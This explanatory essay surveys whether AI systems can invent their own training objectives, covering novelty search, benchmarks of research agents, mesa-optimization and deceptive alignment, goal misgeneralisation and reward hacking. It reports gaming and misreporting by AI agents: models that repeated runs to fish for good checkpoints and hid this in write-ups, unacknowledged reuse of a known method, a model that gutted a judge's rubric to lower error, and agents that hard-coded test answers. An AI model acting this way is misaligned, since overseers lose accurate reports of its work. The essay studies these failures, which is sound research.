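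The remaining possibility is that the system judges a new score by its existing preferences. If a program that aims to improve FID finds that ranking by variety leads to a better FID, it has a reason to switch. But variety is then a means to a better FID, just as J is a means to S, so FID is still the final criterion. If the program switches when its existing preferences don't favour the change, the new score may be independent, but something other than the program's judgement caused the switch.

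People did not choose to feel hunger or curiosity, so if machines can't invent their own purposes because every chain ends in something they didn't choose, neither can people. Singh and colleagues suggest that exploration and play became enjoyable because they helped our ancestors reproduce, and their second experiment illustrates how this could happen. Simulated agents lived for 20,000 steps in a grid with two boxes, which contained food only in the second half of the agents' lives. The best of 54,000 reward functions made opening boxes rewarding in itself. Agents with this reward function learned to open boxes long before it was useful, so they could eat as soon as the food appeared.

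Human goals can still be far removed from reproduction. *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs*, by Davidson, Todd and colleagues, mentions Gareth Wild, who set out to park in every space of a particular supermarket car park. If an outside origin ruled out invention, Wild's goal would not count as invented, and neither would any other.

So the regress doesn't rule out invention. The question is instead how tightly the starting point determines the goals that follow. A fixed S, which somebody chose in advance, determines the ranking of every candidate loss, but nobody could have worked out Wild's project from the principles of natural selection. People do choose S deliberately and can change it, whereas nobody chose the outcome of evolution. This difference affects who deserves credit or blame for a machine's goals, but it doesn't settle whether a machine could have goals of its own.

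### Novelty search

Several methods try to loosen the starting point by searching without a fixed target. In novelty search, a candidate scores well for behaving differently from earlier ones, whether or not it is closer to a goal. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, define novelty as

(d₁ + d₂ + … + dₖ) / k

where the d's are the distances from a candidate's behaviour to the k most similar behaviours in the current population and in an archive of past discoveries. If earlier robots stopped at points 1, 2 and 3 of a corridor and k is 2, a robot that stops at point 9 scores (6 + 7)/2 = 6.5, and one that stops at 2.5 scores 0.5.

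Lehman and Stanley evolved neural networks to steer a simulated robot through a hard maze with dead ends close to the exit. When they scored networks by the robot's closeness to the exit, evolution usually got stuck in the dead ends and solved the maze in only three of 40 runs. Choosing parents at random solved it in four. Novelty search, which ignored the exit when scoring, solved it in 39.

People still decided which differences counted. In the maze, a robot's behaviour was its final position, so a new route to a spot already reached did not count as new. When Lehman and Stanley described behaviour only by distance from the exit, the success rate dropped to 11 in 40. When they removed two outer walls, robots could always find somewhere new to stop in the empty space outside, and novelty search solved the maze in only five of 100 runs. Searching for the exit did no better, solving it in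 two.

A novelty search for losses would probably have trouble with the equivalent of that empty space, because an image generator can fail in endless different ways. Someone would have to decide which differences between trained models are worth exploring, which is again choosing a score. The rule for measuring novelty would stay fixed even as the growing archive changed what counts as novel.

### Interestingness as judged by a language model

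Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (*OMNI*, 2023) argue that any simple formula for novelty or interest goes wrong once a system optimises it. For example, an agent could spend forever arranging cutlery in slightly new ways. Instead, they propose asking a language model to judge what is interesting, since it has learned from text in which people describe what they find interesting or boring.

OMNI chooses training tasks for a reinforcement-learning agent. It first weights each task by how quickly the agent's success rate is changing. A language model then reads a list of what the agent can already do and marks the remaining tasks as interesting or boring. OMNI multiplies the weight of each boring task by 0.001.

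One test used Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft. Zhang and colleagues mixed 15 interesting tasks with 90 boring ones, such as collecting two, three or four pieces of wood, and 1,023 that were impossible for the agent. The table shows how many tasks the agent learned to do at least a fifth of the time.

| Way of choosing tasks | Interesting tasks (of 15) | Interesting and boring tasks (of 105) |
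|---|---|---|
| At random | 3 | 4 |
| By learning progress | 9 | 55 |
| OMNI | 14 | 82 |

Agents trained with OMNI learned more tasks of both kinds, so the benefit doesn't depend on agreeing with the researchers about what is boring. The researchers still wrote the prompt, supplied examples of good choices and set the factor of 0.001, and the standard for what is interesting came from human writing. A language model with fixed weights and a fixed prompt is also a fixed measure, though a much richer one than a formula, so the argument against formulas may apply to it too. *OMNI-EPIC* (2024) extends the method to new tasks that a language model writes as code. A language model then compares each task with the most similar ones in an archive and classifies it as interesting or not.

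It isn't clear how well such judgements match people's. Gangloff tested whether a fairly small language model from 2024 could identify which theorems in a large formal library the contributors had listed as main results. Given one listed and one unlisted theorem from the same field, the model rated the listed one higher 76% of the time. A weighted sum of simple features, such as the length of the proof compared with the statement, was right 78% of the time, and combining the two raised this to 81%. The language model was much weaker at comparing real theorems with duller variants of the same result. It ranked the real one first in 45% of groups, where chance would give 26%. Much of an objective search consists of comparing close variants, since language models tend to propose small changes to a formula that already works.

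People also disagree about what is interesting, and *A Matter of Interest* (2025) found that language models' ratings of mathematics problems generally did not reproduce that range of opinion. *AutoDiscovery* (2025), a system that looks for surprising scientific hypotheses, used surprise as its score partly because interestingness lacked a clear meaning. Gangloff's results suggest more agreement within one field, since a single set of weights kept 91% to 99% of the predictive power for three groups' selections of theorems. One could therefore learn an outer score from what a community singles out, but it would still reflect that community's judgment.

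### Goals written as programs

Davidson and colleagues built a system that produces goals directly. They asked people to invent games in a simulated child's bedroom full of balls, blocks and furniture, collected 98 games, and translated each by hand into a small programming language. Each translated game is a program that scores a player's actions, so it could serve as the reward for an agent.

The system measured a game's quality using 89 weighted features of its program, such as its length and whether its instructions were physically plausible. Training set the weights so that the 98 human games scored higher than versions with randomly altered parts. To generate new games, an evolutionary algorithm then searched for high-scoring programs and kept the best in each of 2,000 niches, which differed in what a player had to do. Half of the resulting games scored above the median human game.

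In one of the new games, the player has 30 seconds to throw dodgeballs onto the top shelf. Human judges could not distinguish the system's games from people's when both came from the same niches. In niches where no person had invented a game, the judges rated the system's games lower on average. Some of these games combined sensible parts, such as throwing golf balls and placing blocks, in ways that made little sense.

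The system generates new goals, but it chooses between them by how closely they resemble human goals. People also supplied the language, the features and the niches. The goals were of the lowest quality where there were no human examples for them to resemble, which is where an independent standard would have been most useful.

### Systems that change their own standards

In computational creativity, a program has creative autonomy if it can judge its work without asking anyone, can change its standards without instructions about when or how, and does neither purely at random. A program with a built-in score easily meets the first condition. A program that meets the second would be a candidate for level 4.

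One proposed design begins with a program that has no taste of its own. It learns what several critics like and rates its work by a weighted average of their opinions, with more weight on the critics it favours. It also remembers its most successful works and has a built-in need to keep thinking well of them. Suppose critic A has a weight of 0.8 and critic B a weight of 0.2. The program values an old picture at

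0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.80

Then A's taste changes, and A's rating of the picture falls from 0.9 to 0.3, which lowers the average to 0.32. If the program can't accept a value below 0.7, it has to add a rule of its own that raises the picture's rating by at least 0.38, for example by favouring the picture's colours. That rule also affects how the program rates other pictures, even though no critic shares it.

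The program adopts the new standard without scoring it against others, so the regress doesn't arise. The weights on the critics, the memory and the need for self-esteem are still built in. A lone critic could also steer the program by choosing what to praise and criticise. Several critics who influence one another would make such control harder, but this is an untested conjecture.

Giving up the further score also removes any assurance that the new standard is good. Such a program might rate highly pictures that nobody likes, which could be acceptable in art. A search for objectives could keep losses that don't train a usable model, unless the people running it put a test of usefulness back in.

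## How often AI agents invent new training methods when tested

DiscoPOP, AutoPref and POISE are all reported successes, so they don't show how often attempts like these succeed. In 2026, several groups gave AI agents open problems in machine learning and checked how often the agents found a new method or matched one that people had invented.

### Rediscovering a human objective

The research group Epoch AI built InnovationEval to test whether a model can match a recent human method that it has never seen. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) summarises the first results. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access to find a new way to train a language model after pretraining, and had to beat a strong existing method.

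The human method was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), which is a new training objective. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, designed it for problems where a failed attempt produces an explanation, such as a program's error message. GRPO, the method that POISE modified, reduces each attempt to a single reward and pushes all the tokens of an answer up or down together. In SDPO, the model reads the feedback and recalculates the probability of every token in its original answer. The loss is

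sum over the answer's positions of the average of ln(P without feedback / P with feedback)

where each average covers the tokens the model might have written at that position. Training treats the probabilities with feedback as a fixed target.

Suppose a program should list the numbers below n, but the model ends the list at "n + 1", and the feedback is "Don't include n". If "+ 1" had a probability of 0.9 before the model read the feedback and 0.1 after, training lowers its probability with a weight of ln(0.1/0.9), or −2.2. Where the feedback doesn't change a token's probability, the weight is zero. On a set of programming problems, SDPO reached 48.8% accuracy, compared with 41.2% for an improved version of GRPO. SDPO arguably reaches level 3 because it takes its training signal from the model's own predictions after feedback, which is unusual, though the KL divergence in its formula is old.

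Neither model came close to matching SDPO. Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain but slowed training. After correcting for time and for improvements outside the rules, Owen and Bye put its share at 15%. Sol also seems to have based the method on existing ones. The full report, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026), puts Fable 5's share at 2%, which is effectively nothing. Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs, which can make a useless method look good by luck. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" and mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, while Sol left its own repeats out.

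GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 later tried the same task, but their training data probably included the SDPO paper. Astra got the highest score of any model by partly rebuilding SDPO, without acknowledging it. Fable 5.1 also tried SDPO but abandoned it after several failed experiments. Neither matched the original result. Making a new objective work is difficult even for a model that has already seen the method, so the earlier models' low scores may not be due only to a lack of ideas.

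An older benchmark, *InnovatorBench* (Wu, Fu and colleagues, 2026), includes tasks on designing losses and rewards. Its 20 tasks come from published papers, with the key idea removed from each paper's code. In one task, the agent has 48 hours to stop GRPO from making a language model's outputs too predictable early in training. The human solution loosens one limit in the loss. With a limit of 20%, for example, training stops pushing a token's probability up once it has risen from 0.01 to 0.012, while a limit of 28% lets it continue to 0.0128. This changes one setting of a known loss, so even a good human answer to a "loss design" task may involve very little invention.

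InnovatorBench gives about 80 points for matching the human solution. Wu and colleagues used it to test models from 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, and found that they did promising work on tasks that mostly needed code but struggled with fragile algorithms. The human solutions were already public, so a high score wouldn't prove that an agent had invented anything.

### Keeping tuning out of the score

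An agent can often beat a published method by tuning it more or using a larger network. *MLS-Bench* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tried to prevent both. In each of its 140 tasks, which cover 12 areas of machine learning, the agent can edit only the component under study, such as a loss or a network block. Shared settings, such as the number of passes through the data, stay within fixed ranges, and the evaluator rejects models that exceed a size limit. Each editable section is just large enough to hold every strong human method for the problem. Lyu and colleagues checked this by rebuilding those methods inside the section and reproducing their published results.

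Each submission is tested in at least three settings, such as different datasets or model sizes, and its task score is the geometric mean of the results. A method that scores 50, 50 and 5 gets 23, rather than the ordinary average of 35. On each measure, the worst human method scores 0 and the best scores 50. The human average is below 50 because different methods are best on different measures. The table shows the areas closest to training objectives, along with the optimisation area and the overall average.

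| Area | Best human method | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep learning, including losses | 41.3 | 44.8 | 38.5 | 31.6 |
| Vision and generation, including diffusion and flow models | 41.3 | 34.4 | 31.2 | 21.4 |
| Language models, including pretraining | 43.7 | 43.8 | 35.0 | 34.7 |
| Optimisation and theory | 41.3 | 42.9 | 50.1 | 45.4 |
| All 12 areas | 42.6 | 34.9 | 36.0 | 27.8 |

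On average, Gemini slightly beat the best human method in the area that includes losses, but that area also covers network architectures, data augmentation and normalisation. In the area that includes generative training, all the models were well behind. They did best in optimisation, where the task is often to lower a given loss faster.

These scores measure performance, so an agent can score high by combining two of the human methods it was shown. Experts who read the submissions found that agents usually did this. New components were rare, and the agents seldom explained why a new component should help. Lyu and colleagues also told the agents to tune existing methods instead of inventing new ones. Opus 4.6 and Gemini each did about as well under both instructions, while the weaker models did better when told to tune.

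Two methods that searched more, an evolutionary search and one that kept training the model during the task, maintained or improved their scores on the visible settings but got worse on the hidden one. In a separate pretraining experiment, agents could spread their compute over many small trial runs instead of a few full ones. Of the five models, only GPT-5.4 did better with this option.

### Counting new ideas

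*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) compared models with human experts and classified their ideas. The model under test designs the experiments, while a second agent, the same for everyone, writes the code. The eight tasks include pretraining language models and modelling human preferences, and each attempt gets 40 hours on one H100 processor. Twenty-four experts worked under the same conditions, and the models were compared with the best expert on each task.

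Claude Opus 5.5 needed less than half as much compute as the best experts to reach the same score (a factor of 2.3, with a 95% interval of 1.15 to 4.37). A language model with web access then sorted 540 submissions from 18 models into four classes:

- Tuned: an existing recipe with adjusted settings.
- Composed: a new combination of published components.
- Modified: at least one component with a changed structure.
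- Invented: at least one component that doesn't exist in the literature.

None of the 540 experiments was classed as Invented, nor were any of about 1,600 further experiments from the most successful runs. DiscoPOP, which blends two known losses, would probably count as Composed or Modified.

The experts didn't invent anything either. Of their submissions, 20% were Tuned, 72% Composed and 8% Modified. The models' failure to invent anything may therefore not be specific to AI. Forty hours of computing may be too little for anyone to invent something and make it competitive. The human sample is also small. If each of the 24 experts had a 5% chance of inventing a component, there would still be about a 29% chance that none of them did.

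*Beyond Final Scores* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports a few new ideas from a larger set of tasks. Seven models made three attempts at each of 36 research and engineering tasks, for a total of 756 runs. A language model classified the best solution from each set of three, and people checked every solution it had marked as novel. Of the 252 best solutions, 111 combined known techniques, 16 exploited loopholes in the scoring and only three were novel. One of the three predicted the next frame of a video from the movement in earlier frames. None was a new training objective, but only seven of the 36 tasks involved developing models.

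### Research without a score

All these tests have an automatic score. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld it in four of their tasks, Claude Opus 5.0's compute advantage over the experts fell from a factor of 1.12 to 0.54. Four tasks are too few to rule out chance, but inventing a method would probably be harder for agents if they also had to work out how to judge it.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, used no score. They took the research questions from two unpublished conference papers and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 in model credits and separate funds for processors. The papers' authors then reviewed the agents' work. Kirgis and colleagues call this procedure a shadow evaluation.

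The agents did all the engineering without help, but both papers were clear rejections, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. They scored 3 and 2 out of 4 for originality, which was not their weakest area. The agents proposed directions much like those of the human authors, then dismissed them after tests on small or artificial datasets. They abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with over half of the model credits unspent. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol had nearly all of these problems.

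Two projects are a small sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had their own preferred answers. In an accompanying essay, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) acknowledge that they are known for a particular position in the debate about self-improving AI. Their co-authors disagree about whether the agents lacked creativity or stuck to early conclusions. But a larger test had a similar outcome. In *Into the Unknown* (2026), scientists proposed follow-ups to their own papers, and none of 135 submissions from nine agents met all the conditions for success.

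### Larger budgets and newer models

These results don't establish a limit on what agents can invent. InnovationEval compared a model's single project with a human method that Epoch AI had chosen because it worked. Most human projects don't produce a method as successful as SDPO either, so a fairer comparison would give a model as many attempts as the whole field makes. Compute budgets have also been small. OpenRSI, a new benchmark project, plans tasks that use between 5,815 and 20,864 H100-hours per run, about 145 to 520 times the allowance in TasteVal.

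Newer models also seem to make deeper changes. Jaffe and Sherburn found that before GPT-5.6 Sol, no more than one in 30 of any model's submissions was Modified. In a contest to train a small image classifier as quickly as possible, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 mostly shortened the training schedule, while Fable introduced new ideas, according to *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming*.

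Agents can also make large gains when a score is available. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026), language models used ten rounds of evolutionary search to find a training method that scored 69.4%, compared with 48.0% for GRPO. But when the researchers trained a model to propose better ideas, its proposals became simple and alike. Anthropic had nine automated researchers work in parallel on training a strong model with labels from a weaker one. Kirgis and colleagues list this among the cases where agents improved on a limited human comparison.

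Many of these gains don't change the objective. Prime Intellect had agents reduce the number of training steps a small language model needs to reach a fixed likelihood loss, starting from 3,290. People have claimed a record of 2,600 steps, and the winning improvements changed the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. A model trained on a different loss would still have to reach the target on the standard one.

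AI companies report growing automation too. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, OpenAI (2026) estimated that its agents completed 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% seven months earlier. An agent can do many of these tasks well, such as monitoring training runs, without inventing a method.

### What a proof has and a loss lacks

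The strongest reason to expect more comes from mathematics. By July 2026, people using Fable had found a counterexample, in three or more dimensions, to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem about polynomials. Terence Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, noted that it was extremely quick to verify and very unlikely to be found by brute force. So models can produce ideas that people had missed for decades, at least when the answer is easy to check.

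A computer can check a formal proof step by step, and a correct proof stays correct. A model can therefore make thousands of failed attempts and keep the one that works. A new loss has no such test. Suppose it raises accuracy by half a percentage point, and accuracy varies between training runs with a standard deviation of one point. With 50 runs of the new loss and 50 of the old one, the measured difference has a standard error of

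√(1/50 + 1/50) = 0.2 points

which is just about precise enough. At 40 GPU-hours a run, the 100 runs take 4,000 GPU-hours, more than either model had for its whole project in InnovationEval. They also test the loss at only one model size and on one dataset. Lyu and colleagues call the general problem "scalable discovery under unscalable verification".

A model's skill at proofs should help with the mathematical part of developing a loss. It could prove that a formula is strictly proper, or that training converges near an equilibrium. But experiments are still needed to find out whether a valid loss trains a large model better.

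Agents are often careless with such experiments. In TasteVal, the people with the strongest runs first measured how much results varied by chance, and later ignored any single-run improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. Agents could also run fewer experiments if they predicted the results better. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from their descriptions and from earlier results. The best models' error has been about halfway between the error from repeating the last score and the lowest error that random variation allows. An agent that predicted well could discard most bad loss functions without training anything, though its predictions would probably be least reliable for loss functions unlike any it had seen.

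### Use in major training runs

As of early December 2026, no major training run is publicly known to have used an objective invented by AI. Companies keep many details of their training secret, so one may exist. In July, OpenAI announced that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped with the later training of a smaller model, Luna, and saved researchers several weeks. Kirgis and colleagues point out that the 81-page technical document published with the models doesn't mention this contribution. Sol could have helped substantially without changing what Luna's training optimised.

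## Stating what a system is trying to do when its objective was found by search

If a company trained a chatbot on an objective found by software, someone would still have to explain what the chatbot was trying to do. Quoting the formula would not be enough, because what people want, the outer score, the training objective and the learned goal (what the trained system actually pursues) can all differ.

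### A support assistant

Suppose a company wants an assistant that answers questions about its products correctly and admits when it doesn't know. Customers compare pairs of answers. A language model writes 100 preference losses, engineers train an assistant with each, and they keep the loss whose assistant a judge model rates highest.

The company values a correct answer at 1, "I don't know" at 0 and a wrong answer at −2. If an answer has probability p of being right, its expected value is p − 2(1 − p), or 3p − 2. The assistant should therefore answer only when p is above two thirds.

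The outer score is the judge's rating. The judge can check few of the facts, so on average it gives 8 to confident answers that are right, 7 to confident answers that are wrong and 4 to admissions of ignorance. A confident answer with probability p of being right therefore gets an average rating of 7 + p, which is higher than 4 even when p is 0, so the best-rated assistant would never admit ignorance.

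The training objective is the winning loss, which depends on the customers' choices. The judge only influenced which formula won. For example, if customers slightly preferred admissions of ignorance to guesses, a formula might win because an assistant trained with it learns little from narrow majorities and so rarely admits ignorance.

The learned goal could differ again. Most training questions concerned older products that the assistant knew well, so its confident answers were also correct. It may have learned to be correct or to sound confident, and we can't tell which from its answers until someone asks about a new product.

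### Whether a trained system has a goal

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) distinguishes what a system is optimized for from what it optimizes for. People designed the bottle cap to keep water in a bottle, but the cap has no goal of its own. The paper reserves the word "optimizer" for a system that searches through options and picks those that score well on an objective represented inside the system.

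Training could produce a system of this kind, because planning is useful for many tasks. Its internal objective would be whatever worked during training. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that gets a reward for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. In a new maze with blue doors and other red objects, it might go to the doors or to the red objects. They call the gap between the training objective and the internal one the inner alignment problem, and the gap between the training objective and the programmers' intentions the outer alignment problem. An objective search splits the outer problem in two, because the programmers first have to turn their intentions into a score, and the search then has to use that score to select a loss.

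They also describe a worse case, deceptive alignment, in which a system does well on its training objective only as a means to some other goal. Their paper is theoretical, and they say the conditions under which training produces optimizers are very poorly understood.

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, questions whether we should expect a trained agent to seek its reward. If a person presses a reward button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin, each press strengthens the computations that led to it, such as recognising rubbish and picking it up. It strengthens thoughts about the button only if the robot was already having them. Turner makes the same point about loss functions, which also act by changing the network.

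Turner answers the objection that training selects agents that get a lot of reward by arguing that it selects equally for everything that accompanies the reward. If the goal is the only red object in the environment, training favours reaching red objects as strongly as reaching the goal. Similarly, evolution selected for reproductive success, but people mostly pursue other things.

Turner restricted the argument to methods such as PPO, which adjust a policy directly, and had not worked out how pretraining changes it. A language model is trained on text about rewards before reinforcement learning begins, so reinforcement learning could strengthen existing thoughts about reward. A simple training method could also produce an agent that plans, which might then plan to get reward.

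Hubinger and Turner agree that the support assistant's goal can't be inferred from its loss. Hubinger and colleagues would want both gaps closed, whereas Turner advises people to stop looking for objectives that are safe to maximize and to ask what training reinforces. He thinks the direction in which a loss found by search pushes the model on real data matters more than where the loss has its minimum.

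### Goal misgeneralisation

Experiments with game-playing agents show that a correct reward can produce the wrong behaviour. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun, a game in which the only reward comes from reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agents still avoided obstacles skilfully but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

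Sometimes the training data don't determine which goal is right. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Either choice fits the training reward, because the target had always been both yellow and a line.

The training objective can make such failures more or less likely. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) compares the usual objective, maximizing average return, with one based on regret, the shortfall from the best possible return. Suppose a mouse in a maze earns 1 for finding cheese, and the cheese is in the top-left corner in 98% of mazes. A mouse that always runs to that corner earns about 0.98 on average. If training can stop anywhere within 0.03 of the best average, it may produce this mouse.

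The alternative, minimax regret, has an adversary choose the mazes in which the mouse's regret is largest. The corner-running mouse has a regret of 1 when the cheese is elsewhere, so training can't stop with that behaviour. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if an agent is within a small distance of the minimax-regret optimum, its return is within the same distance of the best return on any mixture of the available mazes. The proof assumes that training can reach the unusual mazes and that the reward is correct there. In their experiments, existing regret-based methods misgeneralised less than ordinary training, but they still sometimes misgeneralised.

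So a search might discover an objective that leads to better learned goals, but it could easily discard one too. If the outer score is the average return over the usual mazes, an agent that seeks the cheese scores only 0.02 higher than one that runs to the corner, and that difference may be smaller than the noise.

### What a search leaves out

Even a hand-made loss does not fully state what people want a system to do. The likelihood loss trains a model to match its training text, but people want more than that from an assistant. Still, because people derived that loss, they know what its optimum is. A formula found by search may come with only a score and a language model's explanation of why it works.

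Two earlier searches selected losses because they scored well, despite properties that would have been warning signs in a derivation. TaylorGAN's discriminator losses, as printed, have no minimum, and DiscoPOP's loss initially pushes the model towards the rejected answer. Researchers can often derive an explanation of a loss found by search afterwards, as with GANetic. This is harder for DiscoRL, whose update rule is a neural network and may not reduce any single quantity.

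A search also optimizes the outer score, so any flaw in the judge influences which loss the search selects, even if no model was trained on the judge's ratings.

### Reward hacking

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) define this problem formally in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They compare a true reward with a proxy, the reward that training uses in its place. The pair is hackable if some policy scores higher than another on the proxy but lower on the true reward.

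One of their examples is a cleaning robot. The owner values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen at 1 each, but the proxy counts only the attic. Cleaning only the attic scores 1 on the proxy and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, but the owner values these at 1 and 2. If the proxy counts both the attic and the bedroom, it never reverses the owner's ranking of two fixed choices of rooms.

Reversals, where a higher proxy value comes with a lower true value, are harder to rule out when policies can act at random. Suppose three policies have true values of 0, 1 and 3 and proxy values of 0, 2 and 3, so both rewards rank them in the same order. A coin toss between the worst and best policies is worth 1.5 on either measure. Switching from the coin toss to the middle policy raises the proxy value to 2 but lowers the true value to 1. Skalse and colleagues prove that over all random policies, a pair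 of rewards is safe from reversals only if both always give the same ranking or one of them is constant. This definition of safety is strict because a pair fails if any such switch exists, whether or not training would make it.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a language model judge that rated the quality of codebases from 1 to 5, while a second model rewrote the judge's instructions to bring its ratings closer to a set of reference scores. The second model replaced the entire scoring guide with a placeholder. The judge then returned text without any ratings, and the software filled in a 3 for everything. The average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the optimization loop kept the change.

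This is one incident from an early prototype, but the mechanism is general. A system that can change both the judge and the loss can raise the support assistant's rating by training a better assistant or by making the judge more lenient, and the second is likely to be easier. Inspecting the loss would not reveal that the judge had become more lenient.

An agent's knowledge of the scoring can also affect whether it follows instructions. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026), agents received programming problems with one faulty test and instructions not to write code just to pass it. Of the agents working alone, 7% broke the rule. When the instructions also said that code passing the visible tests is accepted, 44% of single agents did (30 of 68). Agents that write losses usually know how people will score them, because the scores are their feedback.

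Models differ greatly in how often they reward hack. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) measured rates from 0% for two Claude models to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026), two agents tried to improve a method using a score they could see. One wrote memorised answers into its code in all three runs, and the other never did.

Selection by a score doesn't always increase hacking. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) reports on agents that repeatedly rewrote their own software and were selected by a numerical score. On 38 test cases from a kind of task not used for selection, later agents hacked less than earlier ones. The designers used separate signals for improving and selecting agents, which may have helped, but the experiment doesn't identify which changes reduced the hacking.

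### Signing off a searched objective

Someone who has to approve the support assistant's loss could go through four steps.

**1. Deriving the optimum.** Let z be the margin by which training has moved the assistant towards answer A over answer B (βρ in the DPO formula). If a share a of customers prefer A, the average loss is a × loss(z) + (1 − a) × loss(−z). The table gives the z that minimises this average for each of the three losses that GPT-4 combined in the DiscoPOP search.

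| Customers who prefer A | Logistic (DPO) | Exponential | Hinge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.20 | 1 |
| 80% | 1.39 | 0.69 | 1 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 2.30 | 1 |

With the first two losses, the assistant's preference gets stronger as more customers agree. With the hinge loss, the preference is equally strong whether the majority is narrow or nearly unanimous. Computing the column for a new formula takes seconds. Baikal has an unusual optimum and improved accuracy, so an unusual optimum alone isn't enough reason to reject a loss, but the person signing should know about it and be able to defend it.

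**2. The second check is for missing minima and wrong-way slopes.** It involves calculating the loss and its slope over every value the model could produce, starting with the value at which training begins. A missing minimum needs interpretation, because the logistic loss also has no finite minimum if all customers prefer A. Training then keeps raising z, but that is at least the intended direction, unlike with TaylorGAN's losses.

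The engineers should test the assistant on questions unlike those used in the search. They should list the traits that accompanied good answers in training, such as confidence and length, and write questions that separate those traits from good answers. For example, they could ask 100 questions about an unreleased product. If the assistant admits ignorance in only five cases, it has probably learned to sound confident.

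Ordinary held-out data may not reveal this. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) describes agents that exploited shortcuts in a dataset, such as giving the most frequent answer to mathematics problems, and the shortcuts also worked on the held-out data. Scoring a model that does nothing useful also helps. In a task audited for *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), agents were supposed to adapt a model to new conditions, but leaving the model unchanged beat the published methods.

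**4. Infer the objective from behaviour.** The first three steps depend on people thinking of the right questions. Searching through the assistant's behaviour may reveal incentives nobody suspected.

### Recovering an objective from behaviour

Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin (2026), in *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives*, built a tool for the fourth step. Obj-Disco takes copies of a language model saved at intervals during training, together with the reward signal that trained it. It looks for a short list of objectives in plain English whose weighted combination approximates that reward. It builds the list one objective at a time:

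1. It finds prompts for which the current list predicts the reward badly.
2. A language model reads how the answers to those prompts changed during training and proposes descriptions of the change.
3. Obj-Disco picks the description that would reduce the prediction error most.
4. It keeps that description only if a panel of judge models can apply it consistently and the trained model's score on it follows a simple trend, such as steady growth.

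Suppose an answer has a reward of 0.8, and the list so far contains only "gives specific advice", with a weight of 0.5. If the answer scores 1 on that objective, the list accounts for 0.5 of the reward and leaves 0.3 unexplained. If long answers tend to have unexplained reward like this, "is longer" would be a good candidate to add next.

Chen and colleagues checked a finished list by training a new model on it and scoring that model with the original reward. In every setting they tried, the new model got over 90% of the score of the model trained on the original reward. The two simpler methods they compared did not consistently reach that level.

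They also examined a public reward model meant to encourage helpfulness. In one run, Obj-Disco listed specific and clear practical advice (weight 0.35), longer answers (0.27) and greater permissiveness in discussing illegal or unethical acts (0.08). It found at least one undesirable objective in 58.8% of 34 runs, compared with 44.1% for a list of 15 objectives that people wrote in advance and none for asking a language model once for a full list. The difference between Obj-Disco and the prepared list is only five runs and could be chance, but a prepared list can't include problems that nobody foresaw.

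A single run therefore misses the problem about 40% of the time. If runs are independent, three would find it at least once about 93% of the time. The 90% score alone is weak evidence that a list is complete, because the list could omit an objective with a weight of 0.08 and still reproduce most of the reward. The results were also only moderately clear to people. When shown sample answers chosen to illustrate an objective, they picked the right one of four descriptions 39.9% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

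The method would need some adaptation for the support assistant because it requires an explicit reward, whereas a preference loss trains directly on pairs. The engineers could use the judge's ratings instead, which would show which of the changed behaviours the judge had favoured. They would also have to save copies of the model throughout training. The result would describe an incentive, and the engineers would still need tests to find out whether the assistant pursues it in new situations. The method also relies on language models as judges.

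### The dispute over open-ended search

The sign-off procedure assumes a finished loss and a fixed outer score. But an open-ended search keeps producing new things without a final target, as novelty search does, and researchers disagree about how safe such systems are to use.

In *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020) distinguish an experimenter's ideal objective, the explicit incentives built into the search, and the incentives of the agents it produces. In ordinary training, the explicit incentive is usually a direct translation of the ideal. In an open-ended search, it is often a guess about what conditions will lead to something good, so the experimenter is more like someone regulating an economy. Small interventions can have large side effects. For example, people released cane toads in Australia to control a pest, but the toads did great ecological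 damage and had no effect on the pest.

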